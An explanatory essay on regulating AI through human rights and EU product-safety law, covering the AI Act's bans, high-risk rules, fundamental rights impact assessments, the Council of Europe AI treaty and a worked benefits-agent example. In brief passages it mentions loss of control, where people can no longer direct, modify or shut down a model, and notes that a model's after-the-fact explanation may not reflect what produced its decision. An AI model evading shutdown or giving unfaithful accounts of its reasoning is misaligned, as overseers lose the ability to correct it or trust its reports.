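# Human rights and the regulation of advanced AI: the EU approach and its limits

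## Human rights, product safety and the EU AI Act: the background

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Its drafters combined human rights law, which protects people against the state and sometimes against each other, with product-safety law, under which manufacturers must show that a lift or a toy is safe before they sell it. While the bill was under negotiation, the arrival of ChatGPT led legislators to add duties for the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The most powerful of these models also raise fears of deaths on a very large scale, because one might help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control. Lawyers, companies and safety researchers disagree about whether a law with these origins can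 deal with that danger.

### Human rights law in Europe

A human right is something every person can claim simply as a person, such as freedom from torture or respect for private life. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024), a paper from Trinity College Dublin, draws on the economist Amartya Sen to distinguish this view from utilitarianism, which holds that policy should maximise total welfare. On the human rights view, society should recognise certain freedoms and accept duties to safeguard them, and a gain in total welfare does not by itself justify overriding those freedoms.

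The main European human rights text is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty ratified by all 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from people who have first tried the national courts. According to the Council of Europe's guide for public officials, the Convention protects "everyone" within a state's jurisdiction, including foreigners and companies. An AI developer can therefore invoke its own Convention rights, such as the right to property, when a regulator acts against it. Because the Convention places duties only on states, a person harmed by a company's software can bring a case in Strasbourg against the state that failed to protect them, but not against the company.

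The Convention protects some rights more firmly than others. Freedom from torture, in Article 3, is absolute, which means it has no exceptions and no public benefit can outweigh it. The right to liberty, in Article 5, has specific exceptions, such as imprisonment after a conviction, but a government cannot otherwise balance it against the general interest. The right to respect for private and family life, in Article 8, is qualified, which means a state may interfere with it to protect other people or the wider public. Freedom of expression and freedom of assembly are also qualified. Article 15 lets states temporarily suspend some rights during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the ban on torture.

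Most Convention rights impose negative obligations, meaning that officials must not interfere with those rights without justification. The Strasbourg court has also read positive obligations into the text, which require states to protect rights actively, including against private actors. These positive obligations matter for AI because private companies build most of the leading models. Some lawyers argue that the positive obligation to protect life already requires governments to act on the gravest AI risks.

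The EU proclaimed its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, in 2000 and made it legally binding in 2009. In EU law, including the AI Act, "fundamental rights" means the rights in the Charter. Its first two articles concern human dignity and the right to life. Its preamble links the enjoyment of rights to duties to "the human community and to future generations" (European Union, 2000), but a preamble does not create rights that anyone can enforce in court.

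The Charter binds the EU's own institutions but gives the Union no new powers. As ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, explains, it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. According to guidance on the European e-Justice Portal, the Charter can apply to national measures that implement an EU regulation, so national authorities that apply the AI Act have to respect it. Many Charter rights have a counterpart in the Convention. According to the official explanations in *Article 52*, a page of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), each such right has the same meaning and scope as its counterpart, and EU law may give it more protection but not less.

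### The proportionality test

Article 8 of the Convention permits interference with private life only if it is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime. Article 52 of the Charter is similar. A limitation needs a basis in law, must be necessary for an objective of general interest or for the rights of others, and must respect the "essence" of the right. A measure that compromises the essence is automatically disproportionate, *Limits on Limitations* argues, and a court need not balance anything before striking it down. For interference short of that, courts use the proportionality test. *Proportionality Analysis* (2019), a study of the Belgian Constitutional Court, sets out four steps:

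1. The measure pursues a legitimate aim.
2. It is suitable, in that it contributes to the aim.
3. It is necessary, in that it infringes the right no more than the aim requires.
4. It is balanced, in that its effect on the people concerned is not disproportionately severe.

A measure that fails any one step is unjustified.

Police use of live facial recognition is a simple example. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. South Wales Police used the system in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. Ed Bridges, whom the police were not looking for, challenged both deployments under Article 8. Britain has left the EU but remains a party to the Convention. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal worked through the four steps in the form English courts use.

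The police lost before the proportionality test applied, because an interference with a right must first have a basis in law that limits official discretion. The force's policies allowed officers to put on the watchlist any "persons where intelligence is required" and set no clear limit on where the cameras could go. The judges considered proportionality anyway because they had heard full argument on it. Nobody disputed that the aim was important enough or that the cameras served it, and Bridges' counsel made no submission about less intrusive methods. That left the fourth step, whether the police had struck a fair balance. In their favour, the lower court had noted that they used the cameras openly, briefly and for a specific purpose. The first deployment led to two arrests, and the second picked out a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Against this, the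 lower court weighed the effect on Bridges, whose biometric data was scanned and deleted almost instantly without any officer seeing it. It found the balance fair, and the Court of Appeal saw no error in that.

Bridges' counsel also argued that the court should count the intrusion on everyone the cameras scanned. The judges answered that the claim concerned Bridges alone, and that a negligible impact does not become weightier because many people share it: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." They accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected when somebody challenges a general policy or a statute. The remark about multiplication is relevant well beyond policing, because arguments about catastrophe usually multiply a small probability by a very large number of deaths.

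The same technology failed the test on different facts in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the underground a week after the protest. A Russian court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law required no record of its use and the government offered no other explanation. It strongly doubted that the law was precise enough, and assumed that the police had a legitimate aim in preventing crime. It decided the case on necessity, holding that live facial recognition requires the highest level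 of justification and that a peaceful protest that endangered nobody created no "pressing social need" for it. The court found that Russia had violated Article 8 and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages.

A court case settles only the questions the parties raise. In April 2026 the High Court of Justice, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), upheld the London police's revised policy on live facial recognition, which limits the cameras to three defined situations and sets criteria for watchlists. Officers had stopped Thompson after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, but that happened before the policy was revised. The claimants challenged only how much discretion the revised policy left to the police, so the court did not decide whether the policy is proportionate. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind the case, is seeking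 support for an appeal on its page *Facial recognition fight*.

### How product-safety law works

Rights cases like these concern something a public authority has already done, whereas EU product-safety law applies in advance, and mostly to manufacturers. The legislature first writes essential requirements, which set the result a product must achieve but not the method. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications for achieving that result. Manufacturers may prove safety in some other way, but those who follow the standards are legally presumed to comply with the requirements.

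The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements. Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, but for some riskier ones an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, must take part. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking, the sign of conformity found on toys and phone chargers, on the product and can sell it in every member state. National market surveillance authorities check goods on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market. The British Standards Institution's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* lists the same elements, along with the accreditation of testing bodies and controls on imports.

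This arrangement suits hazards that engineers can measure, such as electric shock. It is much less clear how a technical standard would specify an acceptable level of discrimination. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, traces the use of the product model for AI to a European Commission White Paper of February 2020. The paper suggested checking high-risk AI before sale, as the EU already does with toys, measuring instruments and medical devices. The Commission kept that design in its proposal of April 2021. Smuha objects that the proposal imposed duties on companies but gave no rights to the people on whom they use AI.

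The EU's limited powers also pushed it in this direction. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that help the internal market to work. Article 1 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, reflects this by listing the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI before a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

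### The AI Act in outline

The Act follows a risk-based approach, which scales duties to the probability and severity of harm. A rights-based approach would start from people's rights and allow interference with them only when it is justified. The Act bans a short list of practices, including some forms of social scoring, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It permits high-risk systems, for example in border control or law enforcement, if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate obligations, which are heavier for models with systemic risk. The Act places no new duties on other systems, which made up an estimated 85% of AI systems when the Commission drafted its proposal,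 according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties have not begun because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deferred them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained core of an AI product, and it becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. Article 3 of the Act, which lists its definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping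 before they reach the market. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks in their environment as well as producing text. The European Commission's preliminary view is that an agent will typically be a system containing at least one general-purpose model.

The Act also divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm builds it into a tool for ranking job applicants, and a bank uses the tool to hire staff. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. The applicants, whose rights are at stake, are neither providers nor deployers.

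### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

In policy debates, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Act instead refers to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the legal category changes as the technology advances. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to such capabilities, including risk to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security.

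Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass death or comparable damage, up to human extinction. Each law that uses the idea sets its own threshold. The usual examples are attacks with biological or digital weapons that a model helped to make, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Neither of the older bodies of law is well suited to such events. A human rights court normally works from a claimant, an interference with their rights and evidence of what happened. A disaster with a small chance of occurring next year provides none of these, and a judgment after the event would come too late to prevent it. Product-safety law applies beforehand, but its checks centre on a product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check. Precautions against catastrophe can also interfere with rights,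 for instance if a government requires companies to monitor what people ask their models. It is unclear whether one law can protect individuals' rights and also prevent rare, very large harms.

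## The case for putting human rights first

Many campaigners and scholars who followed the AI Act through the EU legislature wanted a law that started from people's rights. In November 2021, 115 organisations asked the EU to rewrite the Commission's proposal on that basis. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), which both campaign for human rights in technology, helped draft the organisations' joint statement. The same thinking shaped the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI.

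### Why start from rights

Access Now's February 2021 article *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* makes the argument most bluntly. It calls rights "non-negotiable" and objects to any law under which companies weigh people's rights against their own operational risks. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the proportionality test lets governments limit many rights, and companies have some rights of their own. The argument is stronger as a claim about who must justify an interference with rights. The organisation that wants to interfere must show that a legitimate aim requires it, so someone who objects to an automated decision does not have to prove that their privacy is worth more than the money the system saves. If the right is absolute, no benefit can justify the interference.

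The Trinity College Dublin paper, *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe*, adds that human rights are indivisible, so a gain in one does not excuse the violation of another. A government could not defend a system that suppresses political dissent by pointing out that it also raises incomes.

Courts can also enforce rights, as they did against South Wales Police. Technology companies have often preferred voluntary codes of ethics, and the Trinity paper cites a count of at least 84 such initiatives. Companies usually write and supervise these codes themselves, and nobody outside can enforce them, which is why critics speak of "ethics washing". Rights are harder to enforce against private companies than against public bodies. The same paper notes that people have only rarely been able to rely on the Charter in disputes with private parties, so legislators would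 have to turn the rights into specific duties for companies.

Another argument is that a right protects people against any method of violating it, including technologies not yet invented, while a list of dangerous uses covers only what its drafters foresaw. In the Glukhin case, the Strasbourg court could apply a 1950 treaty to live facial recognition without waiting for a new law. A list can also miss harm from existing technology if that harm looks trivial. Access Now gives the example of software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Most people regard it as harmless, but it systematically misclassifies transgender people.

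Finally, the campaigners distrust the people who would assess the risks. A company that wants to sell a system has an interest in finding that its risks are low. Governments could also press for a narrow definition of high risk. In October 2020, before the Commission published its proposal, 14 member states argued that classifying AI as high-risk should be the exception. EDRi replied that the point of identifying risks was to protect rights, "not to make things easier for companies".

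### What a rights-based law would require

The campaigners' demands, the Framework Convention and the case law on proportionality together suggest seven requirements:

1. Any interference with a right must have a legal basis, in published rules precise enough for people to foresee when it may happen.
2. Whoever wants to use a system must show beforehand that it is necessary and proportionate. Access Now proposed a compulsory human rights impact assessment for every AI application, public or private, with independent experts and regulators involved both before launch and during use. This would be a large change, because courts normally examine proportionality only after someone complains.
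3. The law must ban uses that no safeguard can make acceptable. Access Now put remote biometric identification in this category. The joint statement of 2021, which Amnesty International (2021) also published, added emotion recognition. It called for the removal of broad exceptions to the proposed ban on facial recognition, on the ground that they undermined the Charter's tests of necessity and proportionality.
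4. The people a system affects must have a say in its assessment. What a right demands depends on the setting, and they often know things about the setting that developers do not.
5. The law must require transparency. People cannot challenge a decision if they do not know that a system made it, or on what information.
6. An independent body must supervise compliance. It needs legal powers, money and technical expertise, and it cannot be part of the organisation that sells or uses the system.
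7. Individuals must have a remedy, meaning a practical way to get a wrong decision reversed or to obtain compensation. ARTICLE 19 (2023), a free-expression organisation, warned that opaque systems and scarce routes to redress are a particular danger for the most marginalised people.

### The GDPR and the risk-based alternative

Access Now's model for an AI law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it and to have errors corrected, and requires organisations to make those rights effective. The rights do not depend on how dangerous the organisation's activity is, so a customer can demand a copy of her data from a florist as well as from a hospital. Risk matters in some provisions, such as those on data breaches. But during the negotiations the EU's data protection authorities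 insisted, in a statement that Access Now quotes, that organisations must respect people's rights "regardless of the level of the risks". They saw the risk-based approach as a way to match compliance work to risk, so that a hospital has to take more precautions than a florist.

Under a purely risk-based law, by contrast, legislators first sort systems by danger, and the protection people receive depends on the category. The Commission's 2020 White Paper would normally have counted a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. A system that met only one of these conditions would have escaped the main requirements, even if it went on to harm someone.

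The Act that emerged is still a product-safety law at its core, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, compare the Act with the GDPR and argue that moving away from a rights-based design makes it less able to protect human rights. Leufer and Hidvegi, who also helped write the Access Now article, expect other countries to copy the Act's design because EU laws often serve as models abroad.

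Other scholars defend the risk-based approach or doubt that it differs from a rights-based one. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers risk-based regulation the right way to govern AI. Its attraction is that it spares harmless products, whereas Access Now's compulsory assessment would apply even to a spam filter. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that even the GDPR is not founded on rights, and that the EU uses the language of rights to justify managing systemic risks. That may be true of the legislators' motives, but the two approaches still differ in design, because the florist's customer can demand her data.

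The rights-based and risk-based approaches overlap. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU risk regulation, which once relied on scientific evidence, increasingly rests on constitutional values such as fundamental rights. The Framework Convention also requires states to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm. The approaches differ in how they use the risk assessment. In a rights-based law it determines how much care an organisation must take, while in a purely risk-based law it can also determine whether a person has any protection at all.

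### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its members had negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and Japan. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary that the treaty makes states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI systems, from design to retirement, and creates no new human rights.

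States must implement seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, which includes supervised settings for testing new systems.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a system could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that it is documented, that affected people receive enough information to contest its decisions, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Another article requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing systems before first use and consulting the people whose rights are at stake. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend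 uses that are incompatible with human rights, but each state decides which uses those are.

Almost all of the seven requirements have a counterpart in the treaty, though often a weaker one. Phrases such as "where appropriate" give governments a great deal of discretion. The treaty also has no court of its own. States report periodically to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation, while individuals must rely on national law and the existing human rights courts.

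The treaty gives its parties the most discretion over private companies. Every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, a party may either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe. Each party must declare its choice. Norway has said it will apply the obligations to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so the treaty's practical effect on companies in the EU depends heavily on what the Act contains.

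States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out, though these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty's specific duties might therefore not apply to an intelligence agency's use of a frontier model, or to much of a company's work on a model before release.

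Some websites wrongly describe the treaty as already in force. The Council of Europe's anniversary notice, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), may add to the confusion by calling the EU the treaty's "first Party". In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Ratification is a commitment to be bound by the treaty, whereas a signature only expresses support. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Fifteen of the signatories are member states and could supply the other four ratifications. The treaty would then take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification.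 Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

### The HUDERIA assessment method

The treaty requires states to assess risks to human rights but does not specify a method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a non-binding one that governments and companies may use or adapt. It has four parts. A team first studies the system and its setting and drafts an initial list of possible harms. It then consults the people the system may affect, assesses each harm in detail and writes a plan to deal with the harms.

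The team rates each harm on its scale (how serious it is), scope (including how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The method recognises both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, which makes grave harm harder to overlook when the average outcome is good. The plan should avoid harm if possible, otherwise reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them only as a last resort. The team repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

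Before this detailed work, the team answers "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system. For example, an existing process might solve the problem better, or the available data might be too poor. These questions are meant to help the team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which is uncomfortably close to the weighing that Access Now rejects. But the method also lets the team stop at this stage if the use is incompatible with human rights, whatever its benefits.

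### An example: an agent that decides benefit claims

Suppose a national benefits office wants to use an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, to decide claims for disability benefit. The agent would read each application, collect records from other departments, and grant or refuse the claim. Council of Europe guidance cites a similar system, which determines eligibility for social benefits, and notes that poorer people may be especially exposed to a model that allocates such benefits.

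The office first needs a legal basis. A general power to administer benefits would probably be too vague, for the same reason as the South Wales watchlist policy. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so the rules would have to specify which databases it may open, what it may do with the contents and which decisions it may take. Otherwise the software would have the kind of open-ended discretion that the law denies to police officers.

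The office must then justify the system before launch. Faster and more accurate payments are a legitimate aim, and a trial on old claims could show whether the agent serves it. Necessity is harder to establish, because the office would have to explain why it could not hire more staff, use simple software to check the arithmetic, or have the agent prepare files and leave the decisions to officials. Wanting to use more AI would not be a good enough reason, and Access Now has argued that governments should not treat the uptake of AI as a goal in itself, particularly in the public sector. Finally, the office would have to weigh the gains against the effect of a wrong refusal on someone who needs the money for rent.

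A ban might apply to part of the system. Access Now and its allies wanted to ban AI that gives people discriminatory access to social security, and the 2021 statement would have outlawed software that claims to read emotions. A general-purpose agent makes such bans harder to enforce, because an official might ask it whether a claimant sounded honest on the phone. The office would need to block that use technically as well as forbid it.

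Disabled people and the organisations that represent them should help to assess the plan before the office signs a contract. They might point out, for instance, that a fluctuating illness produces medical records that look inconsistent. Once the system is running, the office should tell each claimant that an AI agent handled the claim and, if it was refused, which evidence led to the refusal. The office should not rely only on an explanation that the model writes afterwards, since this may not match what produced the result. A log of the records the agent opened and the rules it applied would be more useful on appeal.

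An independent regulator would need access to the office's records and probably to documents from the company that supplied the model. That company may be in another country, and it may update the model after the office has finished its assessment, so the contract would have to provide for access and new tests. A refused claimant should be able to appeal to an official with the time, training and authority to overturn the decision and pay what is owed. The Council of Europe suggests that, where appropriate, human oversight should also include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

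The benefits office might well conclude that the AI agent may prepare files and approve clear cases but must leave every refusal to a person. That would be a real gain for claimants. But the exercise starts from one use and the people it affects, so it would not show whether the same underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a benefits office is not equipped to find out.

### Whether rights are too vague for engineers

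An engineer who reads the list may reasonably ask what to build. A duty not to discriminate, for example, does not specify how to measure discrimination. The benefits agent could refuse the same share of claims from men and women or make errors at the same rate for each group, but it generally cannot do both if the share of valid claims differs between the groups. The right to equality does not by itself determine which the engineer should choose.

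Some supporters of rights-based regulation accept much of this. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, criticises the Act for concentrating on risk management at the expense of principles made for AI, but also finds that the available principles are often vague and that designers need specific guidance to use them. The Council of Europe acknowledges that the treaty's principles are "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that they can apply in many changing contexts.

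One reply is that the generality of human rights is useful. People who disagree about why dignity matters can still agree to protect it, and *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* presents this as a core strength of human rights. Courts then define the rights more precisely case by case. This explains why a broad right can last for decades, but it is little help to an engineer who has to meet a deadline before a court has ruled.

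Mantelero offers a more practical answer, a method of impact assessment that combines expert evaluation with the participation of the people whose rights are at stake. He warns against leaving the task to technical standards bodies, which he considers unsuited to questions of fundamental rights. In the benefits case, the office would have to hear from claimants, choose a measure of discrimination openly and record its reasons, so that an engineer could work with the decision and a court could review it.

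HUDERIA is a step in this direction, but it leaves each team to decide how to combine the four variables and sets no minimum standard. Two competent teams could therefore assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. A risk-based law has the same difficulty, because a provider that has to reduce the risk of discrimination to an acceptable level still needs to know what counts as discrimination and how much of it is acceptable.

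## How the EU AI Act protects fundamental rights

The EU's legislators believed that product regulation can protect rights if its duties increase with the risk. There is a good practical case for this. Suppose hiring software marks down women. A rejected applicant will probably never learn why, and few applicants can afford to sue. But if one company sells the software to a thousand employers, a check before the sale protects all their applicants, including those who would never have complained.

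### Article 1 and the bans in Article 5

Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, calls Article 1 a "normative compass". He argues that everyone who applies the Act's later rules must interpret them in light of fundamental rights, because Article 1 names those rights among the Act's aims. This could help a court interpret a vague word such as "acceptable", but Article 1 does not itself entitle anyone to bring a claim.

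Article 5 comes closest to what the rights campaigners wanted. It bans certain practices outright, so a company cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls this a top-down approach, because the legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving each company to do so. Apart from social scoring, emotion recognition and live facial recognition, the article covers AI that:

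- manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty
- predicts from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- collects facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database
- infers characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data.

Some of the bans are narrower than they sound. Social scoring is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Parliament wanted an unconditional ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, but the final text allows it to find victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in specified serious crimes. Police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. None of these purposes would cover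 a search for a peaceful protester like Glukhin. Smuha and co-author Karen Yeung object that a city which installs cameras for these exceptions will then have the equipment to use facial recognition more widely.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added bans to the AI Act on "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December. A provider breaks them by marketing a system for either purpose, or by marketing a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Most of the Act's rules for AI systems depend on a system's intended purpose, but these bans also depend on what it can do.

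The European Parliament and Council defended the new bans as proportionate. They accepted that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that this is justified to protect dignity, privacy and children's rights. They also limited the interference by excluding unrealistic images and intimate images made with consent. This is rights-based reasoning, although the legislature weighed the rights once for all providers rather than case by case.

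The bans have had little visible effect so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported about a year after they first applied that no authority had announced any action under them, although they had been enforceable since August 2025. Responsibility for enforcing them is divided among authorities, and a single country may have several.

### High-risk systems and the opt-out

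Article 6 makes a system high-risk in one of two ways. The first concerns AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an independent assessment. The second concerns systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which matter mainly because of their effect on rights. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
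- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections.

The agent from the previous section that decides disability claims would come under essential services. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but a new area requires legislation.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explain that classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. That works for software with one job, but the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot may change after the sale. If a benefits office used such a chatbot to decide claims, the office would normally become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original company would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody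 should turn its product into a high-risk system. The company could therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, leaving the office to assess a system it did not build.

A provider can also argue that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the use. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of four things:

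- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment
- prepares material for someone else's assessment.

The opt-out is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. Software that sorts claimants' letters by date could probably use the opt-out, but an agent that estimates how ill each claimant is could not, even if an official made the final decision.

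The provider makes this judgment itself. Before marketing the system, it must record its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The authorities can ask for the reasons and challenge them. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Smuha and Yeung argue that the opt-out undermines the legal certainty that was the main advantage of a list. Registration partly addresses this objection, because regulators and campaigners can at least see which companies have used the opt-out.

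*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's rights agency, FRA, examines how organisations approach these questions in practice, drawing on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI in fields such as asylum, education and employment. The agency warns that the Act's broad definitions of an AI system and of high-risk AI could create loopholes. It also observes that risks vary with the setting and that organisations may use AI without fully understanding them, which makes any harm harder to put right. Interviews cannot establish how often companies misclassify their systems. But the agency's concern matters for the opt-out, because a provider that does not understand the risk to rights cannot reliably judge that the risk is insignificant.

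### Risk management and human oversight

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It must take measures that reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, test the system against thresholds set in advance, and watch for new problems after the sale.

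In this process, the provider considers only how much risk remains after its precautions and whether that risk is tolerable. Unlike the proportionality test, the process does not require anyone to explain why the benefits office needs an AI agent, so a carefully tested system could pass even if nobody needed it. The provider makes this judgment and profits from the sale, while the claimants bear the risk.

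One paragraph of Article 9 limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Smuha and Yeung point out that a provider might take this to mean it can ignore any risk it cannot reduce. Under another reading, which fits the Act's purpose better, an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce should keep the system off the market.

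Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers may build controls such as alerts or overrides into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to take. The article does not generally require a person to make each decision. Pavlidis concedes that oversight may not scale to large volumes of automated decisions. An official who must check several hundred refusals in a day hardly has time to read them, even with the power to overturn any of them.

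### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Parliament pressed for an additional safeguard on the deployer's side. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to three groups:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or social housing
- any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

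The duty covers only Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. Other private deployers have no such duty. The bank in the earlier example would not have to assess how the tool it uses to rank job applicants affects their rights, although it would have to assess its software for scoring borrowers. Both systems are high-risk, and being refused a job can matter as much as being refused a loan.

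The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, lists six things the assessment must contain:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the kinds of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. the arrangements for human oversight
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

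The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, a type of product safety regulator. It may be excused from doing so if the authority has authorised urgent use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider, but it must update the information if circumstances change.

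The list does not include necessity or proportionality, and nobody has to approve the result. Consultation is also optional. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, says deployers "could involve" representatives of the people affected, independent experts and campaign groups. So the benefits office could comply with Article 27 without consulting any disabled people. As a public body, it might still have to justify the agent under the Charter or the Convention, but probably only after someone brought a case.

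The Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. Deployers can now refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment they already carry out under the GDPR. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must provide a questionnaire, including an automated tool. Even before the amendment, Smuha and Yeung expected this tool to encourage box-ticking.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* is more hopeful, arguing that Article 27 sets only a minimum. Providers have the same duties across the EU so that their products can circulate freely, but a member state could require a more thorough assessment from its own public bodies. An authority could also decide not to use AI at all, and the provider could not challenge this under the EU's internal market rules. If this argument is right, national governments could add the missing questions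 about necessity and consultation, at least for the public sector.

### Rights bodies, complaints and explanations

Article 77 lets the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the documents that companies and deployers must keep under the Act when their work requires it. If the documents are not enough to show whether a system has violated rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. An equality body could, for instance, have the benefits agent tested on identical claims from men and women.

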